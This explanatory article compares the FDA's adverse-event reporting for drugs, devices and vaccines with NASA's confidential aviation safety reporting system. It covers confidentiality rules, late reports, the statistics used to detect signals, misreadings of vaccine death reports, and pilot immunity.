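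There are three exceptions. The FDA or the company may reveal the names if both the reporter and the patient agree in writing. A court may order disclosure in a malpractice case between the patient and the reporter. Patients may also obtain reports about themselves, but without anyone else's name. The FDA added this restriction to protect reporters whom the patient might not know, and argued that it would encourage reporting.

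FindLaw's *§ 21.20.112 Voluntary drug experience reports submitted by physicians and hospitals* requires the FDA to refuse a request about a specific person or incident unless both the reporter and the patient consent. Without this rule, a journalist who had heard about an accident could ask for the file on it, and removing names would do little to protect the people involved.

Companies get much less protection. The FDA will not delete the name of a business or product on privacy grounds, so a company that wants its name removed has to rely on another exemption, such as the one for trade secrets. The company does have the right to deny that a report is an admission. The device version of this rule, 21 CFR 803.16, also covers the company's employees and applies when the FDA publishes the report. But the rule doesn't make a report secret or stop an injured patient from using it to look for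 other evidence.

Hospitals must report deaths involving devices, but the FDA removes their identity from the public record. *Say What You Mean*, a note in the University of Illinois Law Review, explains that the statute governing compulsory device reports generally keeps reports from hospitals and their staff out of evidence in civil cases. Manufacturers' reports do not have this protection.

The FDA treats doctors and manufacturers differently because only manufacturers are required to report. A doctor who fears a lawsuit can stay silent without breaking any rule, so the FDA offers secrecy to encourage reports. It can name manufacturers without losing their reports, provided that it enforces the requirement.

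### From quarterly files to daily publication

Until August 2025, the FDA released drug adverse-event reports quarterly, through data files and a searchable public dashboard. It then began updating the dashboard daily, according to BioSpace's *FDA To Publish Drug-Related Adverse Event Reports Daily*. Commissioner Marty Makary said that users "should not have to wait months" for safety information. The FDA updated MAUDE, its database of device reports, monthly.

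AEMS, the unified database, opened on March 11, 2026 with reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal products. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026), in *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction*, note that it was the existing drug system under a new name, with vaccine reports added and faster processing. FDA expected AEMS to save about $120 million over five years, because the old databases cost about $37 million a year to run. People still submitted vaccine reports through VAERS, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*.

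The FDA promised to add device, food and tobacco reports to AEMS by the end of May 2026. This would be an improvement for devices, because a MAUDE search covers only the last ten years and returns at most 500 records. Morgan Lewis expected AEMS to offer device reports back to 1986, with charts and comparisons between products.

It is unclear whether the FDA met that deadline for devices. Chen (2026), in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, a guide for device companies published in June, says that the device reports had moved, but in July the FDA still wrote on its download page that they "will become available" in AEMS during 2026. As of September 24, *CDRH New*, the device centre's log of updates, listed changes to reporting codes over the summer but no announcement that AEMS had replaced MAUDE. The public could still get device reports in the autumn, since openFDA updated its device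 feed on October 20. The drug and vaccine part of the merger was clearly working by then, but the FDA had not clearly confirmed that the device reports had moved.

Faster publication leaves less time to check reports. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, noted in *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* that the FDA had not explained how it would verify claims in real time. The quarterly files also contained unverified reports, so the main change is that more people will see them sooner. Morgan Lewis warned its clients to expect more questions from patients' groups and plaintiffs' lawyers, and more misreadings of the data.

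The FDA still publishes its list of potential safety signals quarterly, under a 2007 law, so an outsider may spot a cluster of reports weeks before the agency says it is investigating it. Daily publication also does not shorten the time a company takes to report. If a drug maker can lawfully hold a report of a known side effect for 14 months, publishing it the day after the FDA receives it makes little difference.

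### Alternative summary reporting

For two decades, the FDA allowed some device makers to report certain events outside the public database. Under 21 CFR 803.19, a manufacturer can ask for an exemption from the usual reporting requirements. From 1997, the FDA used this regulation to run a programme called alternative summary reporting, for events it considered well known and well understood in a particular device. Companies sent a quarterly file with one line per event instead of a full report on each.

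The exemption did not cover deaths, apart from some sudden cardiac deaths among people whose heart valves were of certain types and had been implanted at least five years earlier. If a company included an event that didn't qualify, the FDA normally demanded an individual report, and it revoked some exemptions when companies kept making the mistake.

The FDA had a reasonable case for accepting shorter reports. Once it knows how a device tends to fail, another full narrative of the same failure may teach it little, and reviewing thousands of them takes staff time. But it could have accepted shorter reports and still published them. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for a device with an exemption would have found few reports and might have concluded that it rarely failed. In 2017 the FDA began requiring companies to file a companion report in MAUDE with the total number of events, but it still didn't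 publish the individual entries.

Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News brought the programme to wide attention in March 2019, when she reported that companies had filed at least 1.1 million incidents through it since 2016. She found that in 2016 companies publicly reported 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the non-public files.

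In June 2019 the FDA ended the programme and revoked all the exemptions. It also released the files, which contain more than six million records from 1999 to April 2019. The agency says it hadn't published them earlier because their format was incompatible with MAUDE, but it could have posted them separately, as it eventually did.

The released files are also less informative than ordinary reports. Each line lists the manufacturer, brand, model, dates and codes for the type of failure. The FDA didn't add codes for what happened to the patient until February 2022. There is no narrative, so a researcher can count how often staplers misfired but can't read how it happened or what the surgeon did next. A count can also include the same event more than once, because some lines correct earlier ones and the companion reports in MAUDE cover some of the same events.

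Device makers can still combine some malfunctions into one report under a newer voluntary programme. According to TechNation, these summaries go into MAUDE, and the FDA has added fields to the form that mark a report as a summary and state how many events it covers. Readers who count records instead of events will still get too low a number, but they can use these fields to correct it.

### Late reports from device makers

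Everhart and colleagues examined whether device makers report adverse events on time. For each of 4,432,548 initial reports that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022, they compared the date the company said it learnt of the event with the date the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the totals.

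| Time until the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were definitely late, or 16 percent of those whose timing can be checked. They covered 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, announced that more than 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline, but that figure includes reports without usable dates. Reports on riskier devices were late more often. In the highest risk class, 22.4 percent of reports with valid dates were late, compared with 6.9 percent in the lowest.

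Three of the 3,028 manufacturers in the study sent 54.8 percent of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2 percent), Medtronic (19.5 percent) and Dentsply (10.1 percent). Thirteen devices accounted for 50.4 percent, according to Medical Device Network. Large companies sell more devices and receive more complaints, so a high share of late reports doesn't by itself show that a company is unusually slow.

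Late reports also tended to arrive in batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7 percent of the late reports. Its maker sent on-time reports steadily throughout the period but sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Everhart told AHCJ, a journalists' association, that such bunching suggests companies were holding information the FDA didn't have, though "maybe not in a nefarious way" (*Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says*, 2025).

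Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million service records after a March 2020 inspection, and that it had not held back customer complaints. If so, the company had failed to recognise reportable events in its own files. That is less serious than concealment, but the FDA went without the information for just as long.

MedTech Dive also describes a worse case, in which Philips let thousands of reports about its breathing machines build up before telling the FDA, according to ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*. In 2021 the company recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because their soundproofing foam was breaking down. Everhart and colleagues could not tell from their data which late reports involved deliberate withholding, or whether the delays had injured anyone.

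Enforcement of the deadlines depends almost entirely on the FDA. Bexis (2025), a blogger who writes from the perspective of lawyers defending drug and device companies, argues that federal law blocks most private lawsuits over a failure to report to the agency. The FDA's options for late device reports range from warning letters to product seizures and criminal prosecution. It can withdraw a drug's approval if the company reports late, and the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills has urged it to start doing so.

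Everhart and colleagues recommend more enforcement and, as a cheaper step, a regularly published list of the manufacturers and devices with the most late reports. The Oxford researchers already do something similar for overdue trials. A trial's deadline follows from dates in a public registry, but only the manufacturer knows when it first heard about a faulty pump. Everhart and colleagues therefore also want the FDA to stop accepting blank date fields, since a company could otherwise stay off the list by leaving the date out.

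## What public adverse-event data can and cannot show

Even if every company reported on time, the FDA's counts would still not include the number of people who took each drug. Forty reports of liver failure are 4 per thousand users if 10,000 people have taken the drug, but only 4 per million if 10 million have, and that rate may be no higher than it would be without the drug.

The 40 reports are also an unknown fraction of the real cases. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached an official reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent of the reactions had gone unreported. For serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was lower but still 85 percent.

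Multiplying the number of reports to account for unreported cases does not give a reliable total, because estimates of the unreported share vary too much. If 94 percent of cases go unreported, 40 reports would stand for about 670 cases. But in the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82 to 98 percent, so 40 reports could stand for anywhere from about 220 to 2,000 cases.

The share of reactions that are reported also varies by type. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British hospital admissions for 20 types of drug reaction with reports to the national Yellow Card scheme. Reports ranged from zero to 130 percent of admissions, depending on the reaction. Reporting rates differ widely even for severe skin reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which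 4 percent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening loss of skin, were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6 percent of severe skin reactions.

### Comparing shares of reports

Analysts can partly make up for not knowing how many people took a drug by using disproportionality analysis, which tests whether an event makes up a larger share of that drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. Suppose the drug with 40 liver failures has 1,000 reports in all, each describing one event. Liver failure then makes up 4% of its reports, and analysts compare that figure with liver failure's share of the reports for other drugs.

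| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 198,000 | 199,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 4 percent of this drug's reports (40 / 1,000 = 0.04) and about 0.5 percent of all other reports in the database (1,000 / 199,000 = 0.00503). The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, or about 8. If the drug had the same mix of reports as the rest of the database, it would have about 5 reports of liver failure instead of 40.

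The reporting odds ratio compares liver failures with other events instead of with all reports. It is (40 / 960) / (1,000 / 198,000), or about 8.3. The two measures are close here because liver failures are a small share of the reports in both rows.

Chance alone could produce a high ratio, so analysts also calculate a margin of error. In this example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to 11. Under a common rule, a drug and an event count as a signal if the lower limit is above 1 and there are at least three reports, and the liver failures easily meet both conditions. *Sex-specific risk signals and onset patterns of drug-induced peripheral neuralgia* applied this rule to 20 years of FDA data.

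The method still works when events are under-reported, as long as every kind of event is under-reported to the same degree. If doctors had reported twice as many of every kind of event for this drug, it would have 80 liver failures among 2,000 reports, and the share would still be 4 percent. But a ratio of 8 does not mean that users are eight times as likely to have liver failure, because the ratio would be the same whether the drug had 10,000 users or 10 million. The ratio also depends on the drug's other side effects. If the drug also caused headaches and users sent in another 3,000 reports about them, liver failure would fall to 1 percent of the drug's reports and the ratio to about 2, even though the number of liver failures had not changed.

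### Ratios from one or two reports

Ratios are least reliable for rare events. In the Korean study *Real-World Data Mining for Signal Detection of Antipsychotics-Associated Adverse Events*, a single report of a common cold produced a proportional reporting ratio of nearly 28, and two reports of memory disturbance produced a ratio of nearly 56. The researchers counted neither as a signal, but they did count weight gain, which had 77 reports and a ratio of 2.7.

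Shrinkage methods deal with this by pulling a ratio towards 1 when it is based on few reports. One simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number. If analysts expected 0.02 reports of an event and received one, the raw ratio is 50, but the adjusted ratio is 1.5 / 0.52, or about 3. For the liver failures, with 40 reports against an expected 5, the same adjustment lowers the ratio only from 8 to about 7.

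More elaborate versions use the whole database to decide how strongly to shrink each ratio. Jiang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A real-world pharmacovigilance study of FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) events*, applied two of them alongside the simple ratios to Definity, a contrast agent for heart ultrasound. Shrinkage delays detection, because if a drug causes a rare and severe reaction, the first two or three reports may not stand out until more patients have suffered it.

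### How a ratio can change when the risk does not

If a law firm advertised for people who had liver failure after taking the drug, 60 former patients whose doctors never filed a report might come forward. Adding their cases to the database would give the drug 100 liver failures among 1,060 reports and raise its proportional reporting ratio from 8 to about 19. All 60 cases would be real, but the drug would be no more dangerous than before. A newspaper story or an FDA warning could have the same effect.

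Analysts can look for signs of this, such as old cases that arrive together soon after a news story or a sudden rise in reports from the public. AEMS helps with the second because it shows whether reports came from health professionals or consumers. *Communicating dermatologic drug safety*, a 2026 comparison of the American and British databases, found that health professionals had sent 76.5 percent of AEMS reports on the skin drug dapsone and consumers 19.7 percent. The British database did not give that breakdown.

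A ratio can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the drug. Suppose a rival drug with the same side effect adds 100,000 reports to the original table, including 4,000 of liver failure. Liver failure now makes up 1.7 percent of the comparison reports, and the first drug's ratio drops from 8 to 2.4, an effect statisticians call masking.

Masking affected the monitoring of COVID-19 vaccines. Reports on the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines made up so much of VAERS, the vaccine database, that each vaccine was partly being compared with the other. Helen Petousis-Harris, a New Zealand vaccinologist quoted in Tribe's *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (2026), compares this to looking for a brake fault in red cars at a repair shop where nearly every car is red. One FDA algorithm failed to flag myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that the vaccines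 cause in rare cases. Scientists still found the link in 2021 through other VAERS analyses and other monitoring systems.

A signal can also reflect which patients take a drug or how they use it. *Signal Detection of Adverse Events Associated with Four Dihydropyridine Calcium Channel Blockers*, a 2026 study of blood-pressure drugs in the FDA's data, found a signal for premature delivery with nicardipine. Doctors give nicardipine to pregnant women with dangerously high blood pressure, which can itself lead to early delivery. The study also found a signal for completed suicide with amlodipine. That could be a psychiatric side effect, but people also deliberately overdose on such drugs, and reports of those overdoses would add to the same signal.

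### What happens to the FDA's signals

FDA staff therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate. In 2007, Congress told the agency to screen its drug reports every two weeks. In 2016, Congress dropped the fixed interval but required the agency to publish its criteria for posting signals. A signal that staff enter in their tracking system goes on the FDA's quarterly public list and stays there until the evaluation ends and the agency or the company has acted. The *April - June 2022* list included a possible drug interaction with everolimus, a cancer and transplant medicine, and in February 2023 the agency was still deciding whether to act.

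Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed up all 603 signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them. It acted on 322 of those (78 percent) and took no action on the other 91. Nearly every action included a change to the drug's label, and 59 signals led to a public safety communication.

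That success rate applies to signals that FDA staff had already thought worth tracking. The rate would be much lower for high ratios that outsiders find in the raw files.

Dhodapkar and colleagues then looked for independent support for a smaller group of 82 signals, those listed in 2014 and 2015. They found 1,712 relevant publications, but 70 percent described individual patients, which cannot establish a rate. The FDA had resolved 76 of the 82 signals. The researchers found relevant published research on 57 of these, and at least one study supported the FDA's decision for 17 of those 57.

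They offer two explanations: the FDA may be acting on evidence it hasn't published, or it may need to evaluate signals more thoroughly. A third possibility is that the agency needs less proof to add a sentence to a label than a researcher needs to report a significant association. That would be reasonable for a warning that is easy to add and concerns a serious harm. But if the FDA doesn't publish its evidence, doctors can't tell a well-supported warning from a precautionary one.

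### Sentinel and the missing denominator

To turn a signal into a rate, someone has to count the people who took the drug and stayed well. Insurers have that information because they pay for prescriptions and hospital stays. After the 2004 withdrawal of Vioxx, a painkiller linked to heart attacks and strokes, the 2007 law required the FDA to build a system that could use insurers' data. The FDA declared the system, called Sentinel, fully operational in 2016.

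Insurers in Sentinel convert their patient records to a common format and keep them, rather than sending them to a central store. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's operations centre sends every insurer the same program. Each insurer runs it and returns only summary results, which the centre combines. For the liver drug, the program could find everyone who filled a prescription, count how many were later hospitalised with liver failure, and do the same for people on a similar drug. According to the FDA's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), 128.7 million people were actively enrolled in April 2024.

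From 2022 to 2024 the FDA used Sentinel to evaluate 11 new signals for products already on sale. One signal came from a published case of severe low blood sugar in a baby taking nadolol, a beta-blocker, for a benign growth of blood vessels. Sentinel showed how often doctors prescribed such drugs to children and how often low blood sugar followed, and the FDA used the results, with other evidence, to change the labels. More often the results were reassuring, and in 17 studies the FDA concluded that it did not need to act.

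The agency posts the results of all analyses from Sentinel's core system. It also posts the code for analyses that test whether a drug causes harm, so other researchers can repeat them on their own data. It posted 221 analyses in those three years. According to Sentinel Initiative (2024), the FDA notifies the manufacturer before publishing.

Insurance records contain few clinical details, so the FDA cannot use them for every question. They also contain false cases, because a doctor may enter the code for a disease to justify a test that then rules it out.

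The 2007 law's effect on the speed of safety actions is hard to determine. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026) found no overall difference in the time to a drug's first safety action before and after the law, but among drugs that had an action within five years of approval, the median time was shorter afterwards.

Related work on Shingrix, a shingles vaccine, is the clearest example of researchers turning a signal into a rate. CIDRAP's *Why the FDA tried to bury studies showing vaccines are safe*, an opinion article by a Stanford infectious disease doctor, describes this work. The CDC had noticed more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, after Shingrix than after an older vaccine. Government researchers then used data from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. In one analysis, they compared each patient's first 42 days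 after a dose with days 43 to 183, so each patient served as their own control. They also obtained hospital records and had neurologists confirm the diagnoses.

The risk was real but small, at about 3 to 5 extra cases of the syndrome per million doses. The researchers estimated that fully vaccinating a million people would cause about 6 extra cases and prevent about 7,070 cases of shingles. The FDA added the syndrome to the vaccine's label.

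### Vaccine reports read as proven deaths

A report of a death after vaccination does not show that the vaccine caused it, though people who treat reports as proven cases often cite deaths first. If a million people whose yearly risk of dying is 1 percent receive a vaccine, about 190 of them will die within a week even if the vaccine is harmless. During the COVID-19 rollout, vaccination providers had to report deaths after vaccination whatever they thought the cause was, so VAERS was bound to receive thousands of these reports.

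In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Ron Johnson* (2026), Senator Johnson cited a 2021 total of 837,595 adverse events and 17,619 deaths worldwide, and described what VAERS was showing as "overwhelming evidence of harm". The totals can't support that description because they don't include how many of these people would have died anyway.

Researchers have made similar mistakes. *More Thoughts on the VAERS Pre-Print* (Howard, 2021) criticised a paper that had used VAERS to calculate a rate of myocarditis after vaccination. A journal retracted a 2021 article on VAERS reports of sudden infant death. According to Techdirt, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wrote to the journal's editor in June 2026 to demand an explanation. The timing of reports can be especially misleading for infant deaths, because a parent is more likely to report a death on the day after a vaccination than one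 two months later. Reports will therefore cluster soon after vaccination even if the vaccine played no part.

The most striking misreading came from inside the FDA. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, who then ran its vaccine centre, told staff in a memo that "COVID-19 vaccines have killed American children". He attributed at least 10 of 96 child deaths in VAERS to vaccination. The centre's own scientists had reviewed the same 96 deaths, using medical records and autopsies where they could get them. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, another opinion article, gives their verdicts:

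| Did the vaccine cause the death? | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| Probable | 2 |
| Possible | 5 |
| Unlikely | 62 |
| Impossible to assess | 27 |

"Possible" meant that the timing fitted but another disease or drug could also explain the death. One girl, for example, had a virus that can cause fatal heart inflammation. Even if the vaccine caused all seven probable and possible deaths, the total would be lower than Prasad's 10.

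The reviewers still recommended the FDA's strongest type of label warning, because fatal myocarditis after vaccination seems to occur in rare cases. They could reach that view because they had more information than the public reports contain, but even then they had too little to judge 27 of the deaths.

### Restricting the data or publishing it with context

Misreadings like these are the main argument for keeping raw reports from the public. A frightening total can persuade someone to refuse a useful vaccine or stop taking a medicine. Publicity about it can also distort the data by prompting more reports. European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA starts publishing daily adverse event data* quotes the FDA's warning that reports may be "incomplete, inaccurate, untimely and/or unverified", but people who see only a screenshot of the data won't see the warning on the website.

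Officials acted on this worry in 2021, with poor results. Ana Szarfman, an FDA safety expert, warned her superiors on March 1 that masking would hide signals for the COVID-19 vaccines. On March 26 she sent them an analysis by Oracle's William DuMouchel, who had invented the FDA's algorithm. His newer method found 49 cases of extreme masking and about 25 statistical signals, including Bell's palsy and sudden cardiac death. By September the head of the vaccine centre was writing that Szarfman had been told to "cease and desist", according to emails that Johnson quotes. He feared that her work would "feed in to anti-vaccination rhetoric". A CDC official wrote that, because of FOIA requests, the CDC may have asked the FDA to stop sending its weekly analyses.

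None of this shows that the 25 signals were real side effects, and they needed the same checks as any others. In September 2026, *The BMJ* published an investigation accusing officials of suppressing efforts to fix an algorithm they knew was broken. Gorski (2026), in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*, attacked the investigation for reviving an old anti-vaccine story. But the public could already download the VAERS reports, and the raw totals circulated freely while officials held back expert analysis. The emails gave critics evidence for a cover-up when they came out.

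Early information could also help doctors. Bijl, the president of the International Society of Drug Bulletins, told *The BMJ* that the FDA should have informed doctors of early vaccine safety signals, since most are not trained to recognise side effects. The World Health Organization has published its own drug safety signals since 2012.

Independent analysts have made good use of open data, within limits. DuMouchel's analysis reached the FDA less than four months after the first COVID-19 vaccine went into use. The 2026 study of blood-pressure drugs found several signals missing from the labels, including tinnitus and migraine with felodipine. *Cross-national pharmacovigilance of drug-induced intestinal obstruction* screened the FDA's reports for drugs linked to blocked bowels, then checked the results against the drugs' labels and Japan's database, which helps to rule out signals peculiar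 to American reporting. Outsiders have also used the files to audit the reporting itself, as Everhart and colleagues did with late device reports. Apart from such audits, this work mostly produces leads that need records like Sentinel's to confirm them.

Those records are much less open than the reports. In October 2025 the FDA made its scientists withdraw two COVID-19 vaccine safety studies that journals had already accepted, according to CIDRAP's article on the Shingrix research. One covered more than 7 million Medicare patients and 14 possible harms. The researchers found a slight excess of severe allergic reactions, less than one per million doses, which disappeared once they allowed for false diagnoses in the billing data. The health department said the researchers had drawn broad conclusions their data did not support. Anyone who doubts the vaccines' safety or the department can count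 VAERS reports, but very few people have the Medicare records needed to repeat the study.

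## How NASA's confidential aviation reporting system works

ASRS, aviation's confidential reporting system, mainly collects events in which nobody was hurt, whereas most of the FDA's reports begin with a patient who was harmed. Often the only people who know about an ASRS event are the ones who made the mistake. The FAA wants these reports because the same mistake may kill people the next time, as it did near Dulles in 1974.

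### The crash of TWA Flight 514

Bad weather had diverted TWA Flight 514 from Washington National Airport to Dulles. About 44 miles out, a controller cleared the crew for an approach to runway 12. The captain said "Eighteen hundred is the bottom", and the first officer began to descend from 7,000 feet to 1,800. The minimum safe altitude on that part of the route was 3,400 feet. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the captain noticed this minimum on the chart during the descent, but the crew decided that their clearance overrode it. They levelled off at 1,800 feet just before hitting Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport.

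The pilots and the controller had each relied on the other to keep the aircraft clear of the ground. The pilots expected the controller to give them an altitude limit if they needed one, but the controller thought the crew were navigating for themselves and would check the terrain on their chart.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, named the crew's decision to descend as the main cause of the crash. It also criticised the FAA for failing to clear up confusing terminology that it had known about for several years. FAA officials had testified that they did not know pilots might misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". The board found that the evidence contradicted them, according to extracts in *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, a history of the crash on the website US Deadly Events.

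United already had an anonymous safety programme for its staff, and it knew about its own crew's near miss before the TWA crash. But the industry had no way to get United's warning to TWA.

### Why the FAA gave the job to NASA

The FAA first tried to collect reports itself. Under its May 1975 circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, pilots and controllers sent their reports to a study group at the agency's headquarters. If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, except in cases of recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes or accidents. The waiver was more generous than today's, but the promise of secrecy was weak. The FAA asked for a name and signature on the form, and anyone who wanted anonymity had to tick a box requesting it "to the extent permitted by law".

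Pilots had reasons to be wary of the 1975 programme. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA ran a reporting scheme for near collisions that also offered immunity. According to Eisenbraun's law review article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), the FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the agency abandoned the scheme. Many people in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they gave it, and most aviation organisations opposed the new programme.

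Accounts differ on how badly that programme failed. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*. But Eisenbraun cites testimony that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which implies that the FAA had received a few.

NASA's Ames Research Center in California already studied human error in flying, and NASA had no power to punish pilots. The FAA asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports, then sought support from groups representing pilots, controllers and business aviation. These groups agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA removed airline names and aircraft makes and models from the database. Makes and models returned to published records in 1995, but analysts still remove airline names.

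ASRS opened on April 15, 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*). The FAA's waiver had been almost as broad the year before, so immunity alone probably doesn't explain the increase. NASA's involvement, the removal of names and the support of the pilots' groups all came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

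### A report's path through NASA

Suppose an airline's first officer sets the wrong altitude and her aircraft climbs 700 feet above the level the controller assigned. She fills in NASA's form online or on paper. She may also file a report with her airline's safety programme, which can forward a copy to NASA.

The top part of the form, called the identification strip, gives her name and contact details. NASA stamps the report with the date it arrived, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots. NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. According to AOPA, the staff in 2018 was 28 full-time and part-time employees of a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton.

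The analysts first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the NTSB, copy the FAA on both, and leave the reporter's name on them.

They also look for hazards that someone needs to fix quickly. If the first officer's mistake came from a misprinted chart, NASA could send the FAA an alert without her name. NASA issues an "alert bulletin" for an urgent problem and a "For Your Information" notice for a less urgent one, and it discusses some of them in a monthly call with the FAA.

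The analysts then decide whether to study the report in full. If the captain or the controller also reported the event, the analysts combine the reports into one record. They may phone the first officer to ask, for example, whether the crew was tired or another aircraft had a similar call sign. In 1979 about 16 percent of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70 percent of those reporters.

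NASA can make that call only while it still has the strip. It then returns the strip to the first officer as her proof of filing and keeps no copy. Analysts remove her name, the names of other people involved, the airline's name and any flight details that might identify them, according to NASA (2021). They classify the event using standard terms, check the coding and add the record to the public database. NASA then destroys the original report.

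Less than 20 percent of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, a guide to the agency's copy of the data. InvestigateWest, a non-profit newsroom, also reported that staff fully processed only 20 percent. Linda Connell, then the ASRS director, told the newsroom that funding had been flat since 1997. AOPA's later figure is about 7 percent.

The estimates may use different definitions, but the share could also have fallen as the number of reports grew. NASA received about 38,000 reports a year in the early 2000s, according to Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, and 106,087 in 2023. For every report, even those it doesn't fully analyse, NASA keeps a few basic facts, such as the month, location, aircraft type, kind of event and reporter's job. NASA (2017) describes this dataset as internal. The public doesn't see the reporter's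 own account unless analysts choose the report for publication.

Anyone can search the published records online, and people have done so more than 420,000 times since 2006. ASRS staff also run searches on request. From 2014 to 2023 they ran 58 for the FAA, 43 for airlines, 34 for the NTSB and 12 for the media, including one for CBS News on hazardous materials. After an accident, staff routinely look for earlier near misses in similar conditions.

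Many more people read the monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*. In one excerpt, a pilot accelerating for take-off noticed a shadow on the runway, cast by another aircraft landing just in front.

ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts by its fiftieth anniversary in April 2026. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received fewer in February 2026. It issued one alert for every 11 reports in the system's first quarter of operation, but only one for about every 246 in February 2026. Early reporters may have had a backlog of obvious hazards to point out, and many later reports probably describe problems NASA already knew about.

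However, alerts have become more frequent. NASA issued about 156 a year from 2014 to 2023, and its totals imply more than 300 a year since then.

### What a pilot gets in return

If the controller's equipment recorded the first officer's climb, the FAA may learn about her mistake without seeing her report. Two different protections then apply.

The first protection is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA can still use the controller's recording to build a case against the person who filed the report.

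The second is a waiver of punishment, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), also known as Advisory Circular 00-46F. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she lacked the competence or qualifications for her licence.
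- The FAA has not found her in violation in any enforcement action during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is her proof that she met the last condition. If the FAA records a violation, it can punish her for another one during the next five years, even if she reports that one promptly. The waiver has a weaker legal basis than the ban on using reports, because the circular does not have the force of law.

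The system combines confidentiality, anonymity and immunity. A report is confidential at first, because NASA knows who wrote it but doesn't tell the FAA. It becomes anonymous when NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter and removes the identifying details. Immunity, granted through a waiver, protects pilots from punishment even when the FAA knows who made the mistake. If reports were anonymous from the start, NASA couldn't call reporters back or give them a receipt, so pilots couldn't prove that they qualified for the waiver.

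The waiver binds only the FAA. The published record leaves out the first officer's name and her airline's, which is her protection if her employer wants to discipline her or an injured passenger's lawyer wants evidence. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA began running it.

### How much immunity matters

In ASRS's first three years, a timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, not just the person who filed it, and the FAA dropped its investigation once it learned that a report existed. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end this immunity. He said that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 and that immunity had blocked another 116. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might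 have come close to a violation.

Pilots' groups and members of Congress objected. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, found that about 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the agency did not ask NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. ASRS staff examined about 3,300 FAA inquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. Immunity rarely blocked the FAA's cases, although it could matter a great deal when it did.

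The two sides compromised later that year. The waiver now covered only the person who filed the report, and only if that person could prove they had filed it and had no earlier violation. The FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation. In return, people got 10 days to file a report instead of five.

Eisenbraun expected people with an earlier violation to report less, and others to become less frank about their colleagues. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year before the change and several times as many by the early 2000s. ASRS evidently did not need blanket immunity to attract reports, but the totals cannot show whether pilots became less candid.

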